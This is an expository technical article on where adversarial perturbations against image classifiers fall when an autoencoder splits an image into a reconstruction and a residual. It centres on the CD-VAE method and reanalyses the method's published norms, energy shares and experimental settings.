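# Where adversarial perturbations fall when an image is split into a reconstruction and a residual

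## Adversarial perturbations, autoencoders and the split into two parts

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too small to see, that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt image is the reconstruction, and the residual is the original image minus the reconstruction. The two add up to the original image, so any change to the image is the sum of a change to the reconstruction and a change to the residual.

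In *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense* (NeurIPS 2021), Yang, Zhou and colleagues trained an autoencoder to leave in the residual the information a classifier needs to recognise the object. They reported that adversarial perturbations lie mainly in that residual and hardly alter the reconstruction.

If they are right, attacks alter the features that a classifier uses most, which would help explain why classifiers fail. In practice, a detector could search for tampering in the residual, where most of the original image has been removed, and a defender could discard the residual and classify the reconstruction.

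### Classifiers and attacks

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a colour image of h by w pixels as a vector x of 3hw numbers between 0 and 1, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and so 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes a raw score for each class, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and outputs the most probable class. Training lowers a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss.

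Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and found one that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

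The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why with a simple model, a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε raises it where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. With n values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn. For 3,072 values, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the rise is about 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by less than 0.02. In one of their tests, the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99% after such an attack with ε = 0.25.

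Over short distances, deep networks seem to behave much like weighted sums. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in a convolutional network with random weights, a single step along the gradient will very probably flip a two-way decision. For a typical input x with d numbers, the step need only have a length of the order of ‖x‖/√d. Their theorem covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, so it does not directly describe trained classifiers, but it suggests that training is not the only cause of the weakness.

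The literature uses several norms to measure the size of a perturbation. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers in the image. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. These norms can rank the same two perturbations very differently. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031, an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of 96. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation with a value of 1 in all three norms. The second perturbation is about 32 times larger than the first in the ℓ∞ norm but 96 times smaller in the ℓ1 norm. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm matches human perception perfectly.

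Whoever runs the attack picks a norm and a size limit ε. The images within distance ε of x form the ε-ball around x, and the attack looks inside the ball for the image with the highest loss:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the true class and L is the classifier's loss. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, add the condition that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.

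The standard way to carry out this search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name goes uphill. The gradient of the loss shows, for each number in the image, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss. In its ℓ∞ form, PGD moves every number by a small step α in the harmful direction, then pulls back any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value, and repeats:

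x′ ← P(x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y))),

where P is the pulling back, or projection.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and therefore conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. They also found that the maxima PGD reached from different starting points were far apart, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. An image therefore has many adversarial perturbations, and a measurement of where "the" perturbation lies describes the ones that a particular attack finds.

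Ordinary classifiers have almost no resistance to PGD, which cut the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network from 96% to zero. The best-known remedy is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images, but after a decade of work it still leaves a wide gap in accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these robust classifiers with ordinary ones. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Newer models that combine vision and language inherit the weakness from the image networks inside them, according to *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026).

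### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an image of n numbers into a code of p numbers, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both to make the output resemble the input, usually by reducing the squared distance between them. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) explain in their survey *Autoencoders* that this goal doesn't prevent the network from copying its input perfectly, which would leave a residual of zero. The most common solution is a bottleneck, which makes p much smaller than n so that the network can keep only some of the information in the image.

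When the encoder and decoder are both linear, the autoencoder finds the same code as principal component analysis, a statistical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Broad patches of light and colour survive, but fine detail is lost. With non-linear layers, the autoencoder can follow a curved surface instead of a flat one. Bank and colleagues warn that the length of the code alone does not determine what the autoencoder keeps, because a sufficiently powerful network could memorise the training images and encode each one as a single index number.

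Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which narrows the bottleneck by other means. For each entry of the code the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The code itself is a random draw from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. Training then lowers the sum of two terms:

loss = c‖x − G(x)‖² + β · KL.

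The first term is the reconstruction error, weighted by a constant c. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a code entry with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. An encoder that produced those values for every image would send the decoder only noise. Every detail that reaches the decoder therefore adds a penalty, and the VAE keeps only details that lower the reconstruction error by more than that penalty. The original VAE has β = 1, and a larger β increases the penalty. VAE reconstructions tend to be blurry, as Yang and colleagues note, and much of the detail that makes an image look sharp ends up in the residual.

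### The split

Write G(x) for the reconstruction of an image x and R(x) = x − G(x) for its residual. By definition,

x = G(x) + R(x).

The same holds for the attacked image x′. Subtract the first equation from the second, and the perturbation δ = x′ − x comes apart as well:

δ = [G(x′) − G(x)] + [R(x′) − R(x)] = δ_G + δ_R.

Here δ_G is the change that the attack makes to the reconstruction and δ_R is the change that it makes to the residual. (Yang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which flips every sign and leaves every length as it was.)

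This split holds by definition for any function G, trained or untrained. The whole perturbation is in δ_G if G copies its input perfectly, and in δ_R if G returns the same grey rectangle for every input. Where a perturbation falls therefore depends on the autoencoder. The only practical requirement is that G always return the same output for the same input. A VAE draws its code at random, so the experimenter has to use the mean code or reuse the same random draw; otherwise part of δ_G comes from the difference between two draws.

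Rearranging the identity gives δ_R = δ − δ_G. If the reconstruction barely moves, δ_G is tiny and δ_R is almost exactly δ, which means the perturbation lies in the residual. These two observations are nearly equivalent, so a researcher who reports both has made only one discovery.

The word "nearly" is there because the two parts can pull against each other. Suppose an attack raises one pixel value by 0.02 and the reconstruction responds by dropping 0.05 at that pixel. The residual must then rise by 0.07, and both parts are larger than the whole. This happens in practice: on ImageNet photographs Yang and colleagues measured average ℓ∞ norms of 0.14 for δ, 0.39 for δ_G and 0.48 for δ_R. In squared ℓ2 length the relation is

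‖δ‖² = ‖δ_G‖² + ‖δ_R‖² + 2⟨δ_G, δ_R⟩,

where the last term, twice the inner product of the two parts, is negative when they oppose each other. It vanishes for principal component analysis, whose two parts are always at right angles, but there is no reason for it to vanish in a VAE. A large δ_R is thus no proof that the reconstruction stayed still. One has to measure δ_G too.

There is some evidence that an autoencoder's bottleneck keeps faint patterns out of the reconstruction. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reports that when training holds a VAE's divergence term to a low value, a significant portion of an added perturbation stays in the residual. But those perturbations were planted in training data to spoil it, so the result doesn't settle where attacks on a finished classifier would fall.

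In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, however, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) observe that compressed codes can amplify small changes to the input and destabilise the reconstruction. They consider attacks on the autoencoder itself, which are a harsher test than attacks on a separate classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) also shows an attacked picture of a house number whose reconstruction differs markedly from that of the clean picture. This is only a counterexample, since it is a single image and the autoencoder rebuilds images from a subset of their patches. How much the reconstruction changes depends on the autoencoder and the target of the attack, so it has to be measured.

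### Energy, effect and information

Even a careful measurement of δ_G and δ_R shows only where the perturbation's energy is, which is one of three questions that researchers tend to conflate. Energy here means squared length, so a part's energy share is its squared length divided by that of the whole perturbation.

The part of a perturbation with less energy can have more effect on the classifier's decision. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the classifier's score is ten times the first pixel and does not depend on the second. An attack adds 0.1 to the first pixel and 0.3 to the second, and the first change falls in the reconstruction and the second in the residual. The residual then has 90% of the energy but no effect on the score. The example is artificial, but the mechanism is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, where a faint signal that lines up with the weights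 outweighs a much stronger one that does not. To find the effect share of a part, an experimenter has to add δ_G or δ_R alone to the clean image and measure how far the classifier's scores move.

A third question is which part carries information about the true class. This concerns the images G(x) and R(x) more than the perturbation, and the natural test is to train a classifier on one of them alone and measure its accuracy. The answers to the other two questions don't necessarily determine the result. For example, a faint pattern on a blank wall doesn't help show whether the picture contains a dog, but it may still shift the classifier's score. A blurred reconstruction may clearly show a dog even though the classifier under attack makes little use of blurred shapes.

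Yang and colleagues' claim involves energy, information and effect. Their statement that perturbations "mainly lie in" the residual is about energy. Their name for the residual, the class-dependent part, is about information. Their explanation, that an attack mainly distorts the class information on which the classifier relies, is about effect. Any one of these could be true without the others. Detection depends mostly on the energy, since a detector needs a visible disturbance to find. A defender who classifies the reconstruction also needs it to hold enough information to identify the object, and needs any part of the attack that reaches it to have little effect.

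## Training an autoencoder that leaves the class signal in the residual

The residual of an ordinary autoencoder may contain little information about the class, so Yang and colleagues added a classifier to the training. Their class-disentangled variational autoencoder (CD-VAE) trains a VAE, G, jointly with a classifier, D, that predicts the class from the residual R(x) alone. Training uses only clean images.

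### The objective

For an image x with true class y, the loss is

L_G + γ · L_D,

with

L_G = −log p(x | z) + β · KL,

L_D = −log D(R(x))[y].

L_G is the β-VAE loss described above. Its first term is the negative log-probability of the image given the code z. This term reduces to the weighted squared error c‖x − G(x)‖², plus a constant, if the decoder's output is the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed spread. L_D is the cross-entropy classification loss, where D(R(x))[y] is the probability that D assigns to the true class given the residual. The weight γ sets how much classification counts relative to reconstruction.

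The paper gives no value for c, and γ has a meaning only in relation to it. Averaging the squared error over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image instead of adding them up makes c 3,072 times smaller, so the same γ gives the classifier 3,072 times as much relative weight. Anyone who rebuilds the model should report the size of the residuals as well as γ.

### What each gradient does

The classifier's weights affect only L_D, so D trains like any other classifier, except that its inputs are residuals. The size of γ has little effect on D's training because AdamW, the optimiser Yang and colleagues used, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, which largely cancels a constant factor such as γ. In practice, γ mainly affects how G trains.

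Two forces act on the reconstructed image. Write r for the residual. A small step of gradient descent would move the reconstruction in the direction

2c · r + γ · ∇L_D(r).

The 2c · r part adds to the reconstruction what is missing from it, which shrinks the residual. The γ part moves the reconstruction in the direction in which L_D rises. Since the residual is the image minus the reconstruction, the residual moves the opposite way and D's loss falls. (Training adjusts the weights of G and not the output image itself, so G can follow this direction only as far as its bottleneck allows.)

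If the residual at a pixel is 0.10, c = 1, and L_D falls by 0.3 per unit of increase in that residual, the reconstruction term pushes the reconstructed pixel up by 0.20. With γ = 0.2, the classification term pushes it down by only 0.06, so the residual shrinks. With γ = 2, the downward push is 0.60 and the residual grows.

The gradients of the two loss terms cancel when r = −(γ/2c) · ∇L_D(r). A network with no bottleneck would thus leave a residual that points towards the true class, the opposite of an adversarial perturbation. High accuracy on the residual might therefore partly reflect class information that G added to it. The equation also suggests that raising γ should bring diminishing returns, because once D is confident of the right answer, the gradient of L_D is close to zero and only the reconstruction term still has much effect.

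Yang and colleagues describe reconstruction and classification as competing for the pixels of x. The competition is between two terms of the loss. The networks G and D don't compete, because both learn to lower L_D. No term penalises class information that stays in G(x), so the reconstruction can keep the whole outline of a dog as long as the residual also contains enough to identify a dog.

### Why the reconstruction should take the shared content

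Yang and colleagues have two reasons to expect G and D to specialise in different image content. First, earlier work suggests that classifiers rely on sparse regions of an image, so D should quickly learn to use the class-specific regions. Second, illumination, background colours, patterns shared by several classes and objects from other classes are of little use to D but strongly affect the reconstruction error. Because the code has limited capacity, G should encode this general content first.

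Training with squared error only partly helps to leave the class signal in the residual. The loss favours broad areas of light and colour because they contain most of an image's energy, but it does not distinguish shared content from class-specific content. The red of a fire engine is a strong clue to the class, yet it covers so many pixels that rebuilding it greatly lowers the error, so it will probably end up in the reconstruction. Gravel texture, by contrast, is hard to compress and may stay in the residual even if it has nothing to do with the class.

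The CD-VAE paper also makes a more general argument from the information bottleneck, a theory of what a good code should keep. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much an observer learns about b from seeing a. An ideal code z for classifying an image x has high I(z; y), so that it predicts the class y, and low I(x; z), so that it contains little else about the image. The paper's argument is that each task in a CD-VAE acts as a bottleneck for the other, because the reconstruction term keeps superfluous content out of the residual and the classification term keeps essential class content out of the reconstruction.

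This is an intuition, not a proof, because the reconstruction term limits the size of the residual but not the information in it. Dividing every value in a residual by 1,000 makes its length 1,000 times smaller, but multiplying the values by 1,000 recovers the original. A faint signal may well be harder for a network to learn from, so the penalty has some practical effect. Also, since G(x) and R(x) both come from the same image, the same information about the class can appear in both.

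*FedFed* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tried to make the idea precise for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. (The first author is a different Yang, but two members of the CD-VAE team took part.) Each party splits its images as a CD-VAE does, keeps the reconstructions and shares only the residuals, with random noise added for privacy. *FedFed* defines a valid split as one that neither adds nor loses information, has zero mutual information between the two parts, and leaves everything the image reveals about the label in the residual. A split that met this definition would be fully class-disentangled, because the reconstruction would contain no information about the label.

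Their training procedure does not enforce the definition, however. It minimises the classifier's loss on the residual under the condition

‖x − G(x)‖² ≤ ρ,

which again limits only size. To connect size with information, they use the fact that a normal distribution has the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, of all distributions with the same variance. One line of the derivation turns a sum of logarithms into the logarithm of a sum, which is not valid in general. The correct bound for a residual r of d numbers is

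entropy ≤ (d/2) · log(2πe · E‖r‖² / d),

where E‖r‖² is the average squared length. But this kind of entropy also falls when one merely rescales the residual, so even the corrected version does not limit what the residual reveals.

*FedFed* acknowledges that overlap between the parts is "almost unavoidable in practice". It also reports an attack that tries to recover private images from the shared data. Residuals without added noise still leaked image content, so they evidently contained a good deal besides the class signal.

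The hard limit ρ has a practical advantage over γ. Raising either one allows a larger residual, but ρ is a squared length in known units, so an experimenter can set the same limit for two autoencoders and compare them fairly.

### Architecture and training

Yang and colleagues trained CD-VAEs with different architectures on CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, which has 203 ImageNet classes, 257,748 training images and 10,150 test images. For the small CIFAR-10 images, G is a VAE with a few convolutional layers and D is a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer image classifier with ten times the usual number of channels per layer. For the 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet images, G is a VQ-VAE, which replaces each piece of its code with the closest match from a learned list, and D is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier.

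This difference affects how G responds to an attack. In an ordinary VAE, a small perturbation can shift the mean code slightly. In a VQ-VAE, each piece of the code either stays the same or switches to another entry in the list, and a switch can abruptly change a patch of the reconstruction. The KL term is also constant in the standard VQ-VAE, so the β-VAE formula does not literally describe the ImageNet model.

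Both models use β = 0.2. Training ran for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) on CIFAR-10 and 60 on restricted ImageNet. The AdamW optimiser used a weight decay of 10⁻⁶, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero. The paper gives no learning-rate schedule for this stage, but the released code includes two, and its example uses cosine decay, which lowers the rate smoothly. Training seems to converge without difficulty, since both classification and reconstruction accuracy on CIFAR-10 were stable within 100 epochs.

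Researchers who want each entry of the code to control one recognisable feature usually raise β above the original VAE's value of 1. Yang and colleagues instead wanted to split the image into a reconstruction and a residual, and a lower β lets the code hold more detail.

### What changes with γ

To see how the split depends on γ, they trained CD-VAEs with values from 0.0002 to 20 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.002 to 20 on restricted ImageNet, each ten times the last. They recorded four figures for each model:

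- classification accuracy, the share of residuals that D classifies correctly;
- reconstruction accuracy, which is 1 minus the size of the residual relative to that of the image;
- detection accuracy, the success of a detector that looks for attacks in the residual;
- defence accuracy, the share of attacked images that a classifier gets right from their reconstructions.

Classification accuracy rises quickly as γ increases from its smallest values and then levels off, and reconstruction accuracy follows the same pattern as γ decreases from its largest values. The paper concludes that γ = 2 gives the best compromise on both datasets. At that setting, D classifies about 96% of CIFAR-10 residuals correctly, roughly what an ordinary classifier achieves on whole images.

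Detection and defence accuracy neither rise nor fall steadily as γ increases. The paper's explanation is that a higher γ moves both traces of the perturbation and information about the true class into the residual. The traces help a detector, but the class information varies from image to image and acts as noise. A lower γ moves both into the reconstruction, where the class information helps the defence and the traces harm it. Which effect is larger depends on the dataset and γ. This explanation is plausible, but the sweep over γ doesn't test it, since it records only the net result and not how much class information or how much of the perturbation moved.

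Raising γ also visibly changes the images. At γ = 0.002, the residuals of ImageNet animals show only a few highly distinctive details, such as a dog's nose and tongue or a monkey's hair. They show more of the animal's features at γ = 0.2, and more again at γ = 2. The reconstruction becomes blurrier and loses detail as γ rises, but it tends to keep the colours and overall shapes.

The smallest details therefore enter the residual first, when the classifier has very little influence on G. A VAE with no classifier would probably show much the same pattern, because noses and hair are fine structures that a bottleneck tends to lose. The sweep doesn't include a model with γ = 0, which would be the obvious comparison.

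### Different experiments, different residuals

Yang and colleagues used more than one value of γ. The table lists the settings of their main experiments. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier but not the autoencoder, while a white-box attacker knows both.

| Experiment | γ on CIFAR-10 | γ on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training classifiers on x, G(x) or R(x) alone | 2 | 2 |
| Defence against grey-box attacks | 0.002 | 0.2 |
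| Defence against white-box attacks | 0.1 (with β = 0.01) | no experiment |
| Lengths of δ, δ_G and δ_R | not stated | not stated |

On CIFAR-10, the evidence about class information comes from a model with γ = 2, which moves a large amount of that information into the residual. The grey-box defence uses a γ a thousand times smaller, 0.002. This leaves most of the image in the reconstruction, which suits a defender who has to classify that reconstruction. The released code also has separate pretrained models for different purposes, one for detection and one as the starting point for the white-box defence.

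Tuning γ for each experiment is reasonable, but "the residual" then refers to several different objects, and a finding about one may not hold for another. The accuracy at γ = 2 and the defence results at γ = 0.002, for example, don't show that a single split has both properties. The missing γ in the bottom row matters most for where perturbations fall, because δ_G and δ_R depend directly on how much detail G rebuilds.

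### Leaving out the class term

The simplest alternative is to set γ to zero and use the residual of an ordinary VAE. *Identity-Disentangled Adversarial Augmentation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) does this. It came out a year after CD-VAE and shares four of that paper's five authors. The method perturbs the VAE's code, decodes it and adds the original residual back unchanged. It is meant to produce harder training examples for networks that learn from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture.

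An ablation shows how much the residual contributes. The researchers trained a network with each version of the method, then measured how well a simple classifier could use what the network had learned. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.07% with the full method and 86.40% with the same training without the method. It dropped to 75.82% when they left out the residual and used only the perturbed reconstruction. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 60.90%, 57.81% and 47.41%. Some of the drop may come from training on blurry images, but it still suggests that a VAE trained without labels leaves details in its residual that are useful for classification.

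The paper also offers a theorem about identity, meaning which image in a batch one is looking at. The residual, it states, contains at least as much information about identity as the image does, minus whatever the code contains:

I(R(x); identity) ≥ I(x; identity) − I(z; identity).

The proof assumes that the code and the residual are independent, although the VAE derives both from the same image. The bound can also be too weak to be useful. Identifying one image in a batch of 256 takes 8 bits. If the code alone is enough to tell the images apart, it already contains nearly all 8 bits, and the theorem guarantees almost no identity information in the residual. The paper also makes a more useful practical remark that a sharper generative model would probably leave less identity information in the residual, so the content of the residual depends on how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the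 image.

Class labels can also be used after the split. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* trains a second decoder to predict the residual, including the perturbation planted in the training data, from the image's code and a learned vector for each class. This works because planted perturbations within a class tend to be simple and alike, so a decoder with little capacity can reproduce most of them. An attack on a trained classifier fits each perturbation to one image, so its perturbations need not be alike within a class.

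A label-free split is especially useful for locating perturbations because no classifier has shaped it. If an attack falls mainly in the residual of a plain VAE, compression is enough to explain the result without a class term. However, a plain VAE cannot show that its residual isolates class information, because it is trained without class labels. A good experiment would train one VAE with γ = 0 and another with γ > 0, adjust them until their residuals have the same average energy, and then send the same attacked images through both. Any remaining difference in where the perturbations fall would be due to the class term. Neither *FedFed* nor the 2022 augmentation paper makes this comparison, because they reuse the split for other purposes.

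### Splitting the code instead of the pixels

Other researchers divide the autoencoder's latent code instead of the image. An early example from image generation, *Disentangling Latent Space for VAE by Label Relevant/Irrelevant Dimensions* (2019), uses two encoders, one for the entries that relate to the label and one for the rest.

*Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) builds a defence called FM-Defense on such a code. One network learns the class-specific entries from labelled images, with a separate cluster for each class. An encoder supplies the entries that all classes share, such as the thickness of a handwritten stroke, and the decoder needs both sets to rebuild the image. An extra penalty makes the shared entries statistically independent, so that each controls one feature. To test an image, the defender varies one entry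 a hundred times and counts how often the classifier's answer stays the same. Changing the stroke thickness often changes the answer for an attacked image but tends not to for a clean one. At one threshold, the detector caught 99.9% of attacks on handwritten digits but accepted only 13% of clean images.

In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Example Detection by Disentangled Representation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) build a detector that uses the raw scores of the classifier under attack as the class part. A separate encoder supplies what they call the semantic part. During training, the decoder also receives mismatched pairs, such as the semantic part of a cat picture with the scores of a truck, and learns to produce something different from the original cat. An attacked image is a mismatch of the same kind, because its appearance belongs to one class and its scores to another. The decoder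 therefore reconstructs it poorly, and the large reconstruction error indicates an attack.

This design may be good for detection, but it can't provide evidence about where attacks fall. Its class part is the classifier's scores, which any successful attack changes by definition, whatever the perturbation looks like.

*Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection* (2019) uses a separate VAE for each class and divides each VAE's code into robust and vulnerable entries. The robust entries determine the predicted class, and unusual values in the vulnerable entries indicate an attack. Because the encoder processes both clean and attacked images, the attacks help define what counts as vulnerable, and the split may differ for an attack the model was not trained on.

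A split code also doesn't yield a unique split of the perturbation in pixels. The decoder combines its inputs non-linearly, so each input's share of the change depends on which one changes first. Suppose a decoder multiplies a shared entry s by a class entry c, and an attack changes s from 1 to 2 and c from 1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 6. Of those 5 added units, s accounts for 1 if it changes first and 3 if it changes second, and c accounts for the rest. Some detail is also left over because the decoder can't rebuild it from either part. In a pixel split, by contrast, δ_G and δ_R always add up to δ, and a researcher can look at both as images.

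Yang and colleagues look for perturbations in the class-dependent part of the image, but they note that an earlier method, which split the code instead of the pixels, looked in the part unrelated to the class. They take this as a sign that pixel splits and code splits can have very different properties. The meaning of "the class-dependent part" therefore depends on the model, so any claim that attacks fall there has to specify the autoencoder, the weight on the class term and the size of the residual.

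## Measuring how much of the perturbation falls in each part

To find out where perturbations fall, Yang and colleagues split clean and attacked versions of the same images and compared the parts. Their procedure works with any autoencoder:

1. Train the autoencoder on clean images.
2. Separately train an ordinary classifier on whole, clean images. They used a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for restricted ImageNet.
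3. Attack that classifier on test images, and keep each attacked image x′ together with its original x. They used PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.
4. Run x and x′ through the autoencoder to get G(x) and G(x′), then subtract to get R(x) and R(x′).
5. Compute δ, δ_G and δ_R for every image, and report the average length of each.

PGD attacks a separate classifier, not D, which helped to train the autoencoder. It follows only the separate classifier's gradients, so nothing in the attack steers the perturbation towards or away from details that G can reproduce. An attack that went through the autoencoder could give a very different result. Yang and colleagues expect a white-box attack on a classifier of reconstructions to distort mainly G(x), in which case δ_G could be the larger part.

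The paper does not state how many steps PGD took in this measurement. The iterative attacks took 5 steps in its detection experiments and 100 in its grey-box defence experiments. Anyone who repeats the measurement should report the number of steps, because a longer attack may produce a different perturbation.

### The published norms

These are the average norms for standard classifiers:

| | CIFAR-10: ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ImageNet: ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
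|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2,550 | 53.06 | 1.97 | 142,830 | 427.99 | 2.49 |
| G(x) | 2,390 | 49.56 | 1.85 | 133,680 | 397.77 | 2.08 |
| R(x) | 538 | 12.72 | 1.13 | 36,760 | 127.95 | 2.45 |
| δ | 289 | 5.60 | 0.13 | 13,650 | 39.09 | 0.14 |
| δ_G | 48 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 4,150 | 16.56 | 0.39 |
| δ_R | 277 | 5.42 | 0.19 | 13,780 | 40.97 | 0.48 |

The pixel values cannot run from 0 to 1 here. On that scale, a limit of 8/255 allows a change of at most 0.031, but the largest changes in the table are 0.13 and 0.14, and the images contain values above 2. The images were probably preprocessed in the usual way, by subtracting the mean of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation. Those standard deviations are roughly 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.225 on ImageNet, and dividing 0.031 by them gives about 0.13 and 0.14. In 0-to-1 units, the CIFAR-10 perturbation has a length of about 1.4,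 below the maximum of 1.74 for a change of 8/255 in every value.

The rescaling hardly affects comparisons between δ, δ_G and δ_R, because the three colour channels have similar standard deviations and the means cancel when images are subtracted. But it changes the lengths of x and G(x), so any metric that uses them depends on the preprocessing.

### Energy shares and the cross term

On CIFAR-10 the two parts look almost like separate containers. δ_R is nearly as long as δ, and δ_G is a fifth as long. On ImageNet, however, δ_R is longer than the whole perturbation. The reason is the cross term, 2⟨δ_G, δ_R⟩, which is what remains of ‖δ‖² after subtracting ‖δ_G‖² and ‖δ_R‖²:

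- CIFAR-10: 31.36 = 1.23 + 29.38 + 0.75
- ImageNet: 1,528 = 274 + 1,679 − 425

Dividing by ‖δ‖² gives the energy shares:

| | δ_G | δ_R | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4% | 94% | 2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 18% | 110% | −28% |

These shares are approximate because they use the square of the average length rather than the average of the squared lengths. The two differ by the variance, which follows from the standard deviations the paper reports. Correcting for it changes no share in the table by more than half a percentage point. The corrected shares are still ratios of averages, and individual images will differ. On ImageNet, the length of δ_G has a standard deviation of 2.47. An image one standard deviation below the average would have about 13% of the energy in δ_G, and an image one standard deviation above it would have about 24%.

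A share can exceed 100% because δ_G and δ_R partly cancel. Shrink the ImageNet perturbation to length 1 and draw it as a horizontal arrow from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The three norms then determine a triangle, and the two parts are approximately

δ_G = (0.04, 0.42) and δ_R = (0.96, −0.42).

The two pairs add up to (1, 0) because the reconstruction and the residual add up to the image. The reconstruction reproduces about 4% of the perturbation, but it also changes by 0.42 in a direction perpendicular to it. The residual must change by −0.42 in that direction to cancel this, so the energy of δ_R is 0.96² + 0.42², or about 1.10. On CIFAR-10 the pairs are (0.05, 0.19) and (0.95, −0.19), so the perpendicular change is less than half as large.

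The horizontal coordinate is a useful second measure, which can be called the aligned share. For the reconstruction it is

⟨δ_G, δ⟩ / ‖δ‖² = (‖δ‖² + ‖δ_G‖² − ‖δ_R‖²) / 2‖δ‖².

The aligned shares of the two parts always add up to 100%. The reconstruction's share is about 5% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet, so by this measure about 95% of the perturbation is missing from the reconstruction on both datasets. The datasets differ in how much the reconstruction changes in directions perpendicular to the perturbation. The aligned share doesn't measure that change, so it could be zero even if the reconstruction changed drastically. The energy share of δ_G is therefore needed as well, because a classifier that takes G(x′) as input receives all of δ_G, including the perpendicular part.

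The sideways change on ImageNet may come from the VQ-VAE, whose reconstruction can jump in places when an attack switches part of the code to another entry. The norms are consistent with such jumps. The largest single change in the ImageNet reconstruction is 0.39, nearly three times the largest change in the input. On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary VAE, the largest change in the reconstruction is smaller than the largest change in the input. But image size, training data and possibly γ also differ between the two experiments, and the paper does not report how many code entries switched.

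An experimenter has to decode the image and measure δ_G in pixels, because many codes can switch with little effect. Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, added noise to the codes of two VQ-VAEs. In the model with a list of 16,384 entries, they could switch about 27% of the codes with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, while the model with 1,024 entries began to deteriorate at about 10%. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, found that a small random perturbation switched 75% of the codes for medical scans without harming the answers of a model that read them.

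### What "in the residual" means

An energy share measures how much of the perturbation is in the residual, but not which pixels it occupies. Yang and colleagues say the residual highlights sparse regions, such as a dog's ears and nose, and suggest that these regions narrow the search for an attack. Their norms allow a rough check of this sparsity. For a vector with k equal non-zero entries, the squared ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm equals k, so the squared ratio estimates how many values in an image account for most of a pattern.

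Out of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the estimate is about 1,790 for the clean residual R(x), about 2,600 for the change to the residual, δ_R, and about 2,660 for the original perturbation, δ. Both δ_R and δ are therefore spread over nearly the whole image. Even R(x) is only slightly more concentrated than random values from a normal distribution, for which the estimate would be about 1,960. The perturbation may still be stronger around ears and noses, but the averages don't show it. Saying that the perturbation is "in the residual" means only that G failed to reproduce it.

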